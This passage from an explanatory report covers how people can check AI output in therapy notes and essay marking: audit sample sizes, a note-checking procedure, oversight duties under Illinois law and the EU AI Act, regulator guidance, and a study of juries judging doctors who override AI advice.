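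An appeal is useful only if someone quickly reviews the work again without relying on the AI's output. The Australian nursing student who waited six months was cleared too late for some job applications. In England, students taking important exams can ask for a second human review. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that the head of the exam regulator told MPs this system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker.

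### How many notes to audit

A small audit can find nothing simply by luck. If a share *p* of notes contains an error, the chance that a random sample of *n* notes includes at least one of them is:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 2% of notes contain an error, the clinic needs to audit at least 149 notes to have a 95% chance of seeing an error (ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3). If the auditor notices only half of the errors, she will see one in just 1% of notes, and the clinic needs to audit 299.

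| Share of notes with an error | Notes needed if the auditor catches every error | Notes needed if she catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 10 | 22 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,197 |

The 26% in the table is the earlier estimate of the share of 20-sentence notes that contain at least one invented statement. A clinic could discover a problem that common in an afternoon. Finding rare errors, such as an invented suicidal thought, takes far larger samples. If 2% of notes contain an error, a supervisor who audits 20 notes has only a 33% chance of seeing one.

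If an auditor who catches every error finds none in 149 notes, the clinic can be reasonably confident that the error rate is below about 2%, but not that it is zero. If the auditor finds three errors, the estimated rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%. That range is too wide to show whether a new version of the software is better than the old one.

Reading 149 session transcripts at 26 minutes each takes about 65 hours, or 5 hours a week for three months. Listening to the 50-minute recordings instead takes about 124 hours but also reveals transcription errors. Clinics that use the same scribe could pool their audits to learn how often it makes mistakes. Each clinic would still need to measure how many of those mistakes its own therapists catch.

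### Checking a therapy note

A therapist can't listen to every session again, but she can check the statements that would do the most harm if they were wrong. One workable procedure is:

1. Before opening the draft, she writes down what she remembers about risk, medication and diagnosis.
2. She finds each statement in the draft about risk, then medication, then diagnosis, and plays the part of the recording it came from. She listens for who said it, whether it was about the past or the present, and how certain the person sounded.
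3. She compares the draft with her own list and searches the transcript for words such as "tablets" or "die", to find anything the draft left out.
4. She corrects the draft and signs it, and the software stores both versions.
5. The clinic keeps the recording until it has drawn its audit sample and checked those notes, then deletes it by a date the client has agreed to.

Suppose the draft says that the client "denied suicidal thoughts" and "has stopped medication". On the recording, the client pauses and says "not really" when asked about suicide. The therapist replaces the denial with the client's words and phones to ask again, because the recording doesn't make clear what the client meant. She also hears the client say "I thought about stopping my tablets" on the recording, and corrects the second statement. Her own list includes ibuprofen for back pain, which the draft omits. The client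 also takes lithium, so she contacts the prescriber that day.

The therapist's list helps her catch omissions, which she can't find by checking only what the draft contains. It won't help if she has forgotten the ibuprofen too.

If a note has four statements to check and each takes a minute, the procedure adds 4 minutes per note, or 1 hour and 40 minutes a week for 25 notes. That is most of the 2 hours that the median user in the National Register's survey thought AI saved, although a therapist whose scribe saves her more would still save considerable time overall. None of the trials of checking measures tested this sequence, so a clinic that adopts it should plant some errors to see whether it works.

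### Checking a set of essay marks

Suppose a teacher has marked 120 essays with the help of marks proposed by an AI. Each essay is marked out of 100, and 60 is the boundary between two grades. A colleague re-marks 20 essays chosen at random, plus all 25 essays that scored within 5 marks of the boundary. If 4 essays are in both groups, she has 41 to mark, which takes about 7 hours at 10 minutes each. She gets clean copies in mixed order, without the AI's comments, the AI's or the teacher's marks, or any sign of which essays are borderline.

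The random essays show whether the whole set is too harsh or too generous. Suppose the colleague's marks are 3 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of 5. The 95% margin of error is:

margin = 2.09 × 5 / √20 ≈ 2.3 points

The true difference is then probably between 0.7 and 5.3 points, so the first set of marks does seem harsher. The AI may have led the teacher to give lower marks, or the colleague may be more generous. They can check by having the colleague re-mark some essays that the teacher marked without AI. If the gap is just as large, the software probably isn't the cause.

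Each borderline essay needs its own decision. The colleague should re-mark essays just above 60 as well as those just below, since checking only the lower ones could only raise grades. If the teacher gave an essay 56 and the colleague gives it 62, averaging the marks to 59 could preserve half of an error that came from the AI. A third person who has seen neither mark can decide instead. The borderline essays should stay out of the calculation for the whole set, because including them would give too much weight to essays of one standard.

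A sample of 20 essays is too small to reveal a slight bias against one group of students. If the differences between AI and human marks have a standard deviation of 1 point, a school would need about 390 essays from each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting that the AI, compared with human markers, takes an average of 0.2 points more from one group than the other. Only an exam board or a large group of schools could collect that many, not a single teacher.

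### The Illinois law on AI in therapy

Illinois's 2025 *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* lets therapists use AI to prepare client records, including therapy notes, if they keep "full responsibility" for its outputs. If the AI records or transcribes a session, the therapist must tell the client in writing what it is for and get the client's consent. AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

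The Act requires "review and approval" of AI-generated treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations but doesn't define either word. A therapist who skims a plan and approves it could argue that she has complied. The Act doesn't explicitly require therapists to review session notes, though they have a general responsibility for AI outputs. A therapist is therefore responsible for a false note, but the law doesn't require anyone to compare the note with the session.

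The Act also excludes physicians from its definition of a licensed professional, so its duties for therapists don't cover a psychiatrist who uses the same scribe. The ban on detecting mental states could conceivably apply to a scribe that describes a client's mood as "euphoric", but the Act doesn't define what counts as detection either.

### The EU AI Act

European law requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The company must also enable them "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, which the article calls automation bias.

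Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. Skitka's forewarned students followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many unannounced events. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness duty would be hard to enforce, and that the law focuses on the companies that supply AI and so doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Suppliers can't control, for example, how many essays a teacher has to mark.

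Article 14 has one much stricter rule, for remote biometric systems such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. The rule has exceptions for policing and border control, and there is no equivalent for marks or school placements.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires schools and other users of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. These duties would help an auditor, and a student who knows about the AI can appeal. But a school could meet these duties without measuring how many wrong marks its teachers catch.

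The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* includes among its examples of high-risk uses software that proposes grades for work that counts towards a final result, and software that recommends placements for pupils with special needs. Comparing homework with a database to find plagiarism is not high-risk, because it doesn't involve live monitoring of a test. The same reasoning would probably exclude an AI-writing detector, although the examples don't mention one. If so, the dean with a flagged essay would have no duty under these rules to look for other evidence.

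None of these duties applies to education yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, and the duties now take effect on 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A state school could therefore keep using an older marking system for almost four more years before the oversight rules covered it.

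### Guidance for psychologists

A work group of American psychologists published the most specific professional advice in September 2026. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026) recommends that psychologists reason independently before consulting AI whenever feasible, verify its output, protect confidential data, and review AI-assisted notes before filing them. The society is a division of the American Psychological Association, but the work group stresses that its advice is neither the association's policy nor a practice guideline.

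The work group points out that psychologists can't see an omission when they review AI text if they don't know what is missing, and it cites Qazi's first trial as evidence that awareness alone isn't enough. It concludes that safeguards have to be structural. It also advises analysing AI text critically instead of lightly editing it as a draft.

This is closer to a working check than the Illinois law is, because it asks for verification and puts the psychologist's own reasoning first. But it is voluntary, and a busy psychologist can easily use the phrase "whenever feasible" to skip it. The four recommendations also leave her to decide what to verify and against what evidence. A clinic could make them more useful by specifying which statements to check against the recording.

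### Exam regulators

England's exam regulator, Ofqual (2024), told exam boards and other awarding organisations in September 2023 that AI must not be the sole marker of a student's work. Its rules require human judgement, and it was also concerned about bias, inaccuracy and marks that nobody could explain. Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026 but kept its regulatory approach, according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from an association for teachers of deaf children.

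In January, Ofqual (2026) described AI as promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. Its chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that AI could help detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marks, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. This use is sensible because the examiner has already given a mark.

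The ban on using AI as the sole marker doesn't guarantee that the human marker adds anything. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that the ban also applies when a school or college does the marking. Ofqual defines an assessor as a person who uses a set of criteria to judge what a student has achieved. A teacher who accepts every proposed mark without reading the work is arguably not an assessor by this definition, but her signature would look the same as a careful marker's.

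Exam boards are better placed than clinics to notice such a teacher, because they already know how to test markers with answers that have agreed marks. Such tests come much closer to an effective check than requiring a human marker does. Ofqual's rules cover regulated qualifications such as A-levels, not university degrees or everyday homework.

### How juries and experts judge a doctor who overrides AI

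Holding professionals responsible for the outcome could also push them to agree with AI if that looks safer in court. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Each participant read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had followed or rejected its advice.

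The American and German adults imagined they were jurors in a malpractice case, and the physicians imagined they were medical experts in one. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The Americans' ratings averaged 5.45 when the doctor followed the AI's advice to use the standard dose and 4.74 when the doctor rejected it. The German physicians' ratings averaged 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, ratings were similar whether the doctor followed or rejected the advice.

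The gap of about 0.7 points isn't purely an effect of disagreeing with AI, because a doctor who rejected the standard dose also gave an unusual treatment. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two:

| Participants and dose given | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, standard | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
| American adults, non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |
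| German physicians, standard | 6.03 | 5.79 | 0.24 |
| German physicians, non-standard | about 6.06 | 5.31 | about 0.75 |
| German adults, standard | 5.24 | 4.94 | 0.30 |
| German adults, non-standard | 4.80 | 4.73 | 0.07 |

The paper gives one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale, so the table uses the value that its confidence interval implies. The AI's support improved the American ratings by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. For German physicians judging the standard dose and German adults judging the non-standard one, the difference could be due to chance.

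Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. Their results also suggest that doctors have an incentive to defer to it. A psychiatrist who rejects a tool's conventional recommendation because she knows something about the patient's history may look less reasonable if the patient is later harmed. Accepting the recommendation without checking it would not make her look worse.

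The incentive is probably modest. All the averages were above the middle of the scale, so participants tended to find even the doctors who rejected the AI's advice reasonable. The study used a single cancer case, and the researchers excluded nearly half of the American participants for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks. Rating a doctor after reading a short vignette is also very different from reaching a verdict after days of expert testimony.

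The vignettes varied the advice and the decision, but not how carefully the doctor had checked the advice. A follow-up experiment could add a note in which the doctor explains what she compared the advice with and why she rejected it. If jurors judged her more favorably because of the note, then keeping such notes would protect staff who override the software for good reasons, as well as helping the clinic audit its staff.
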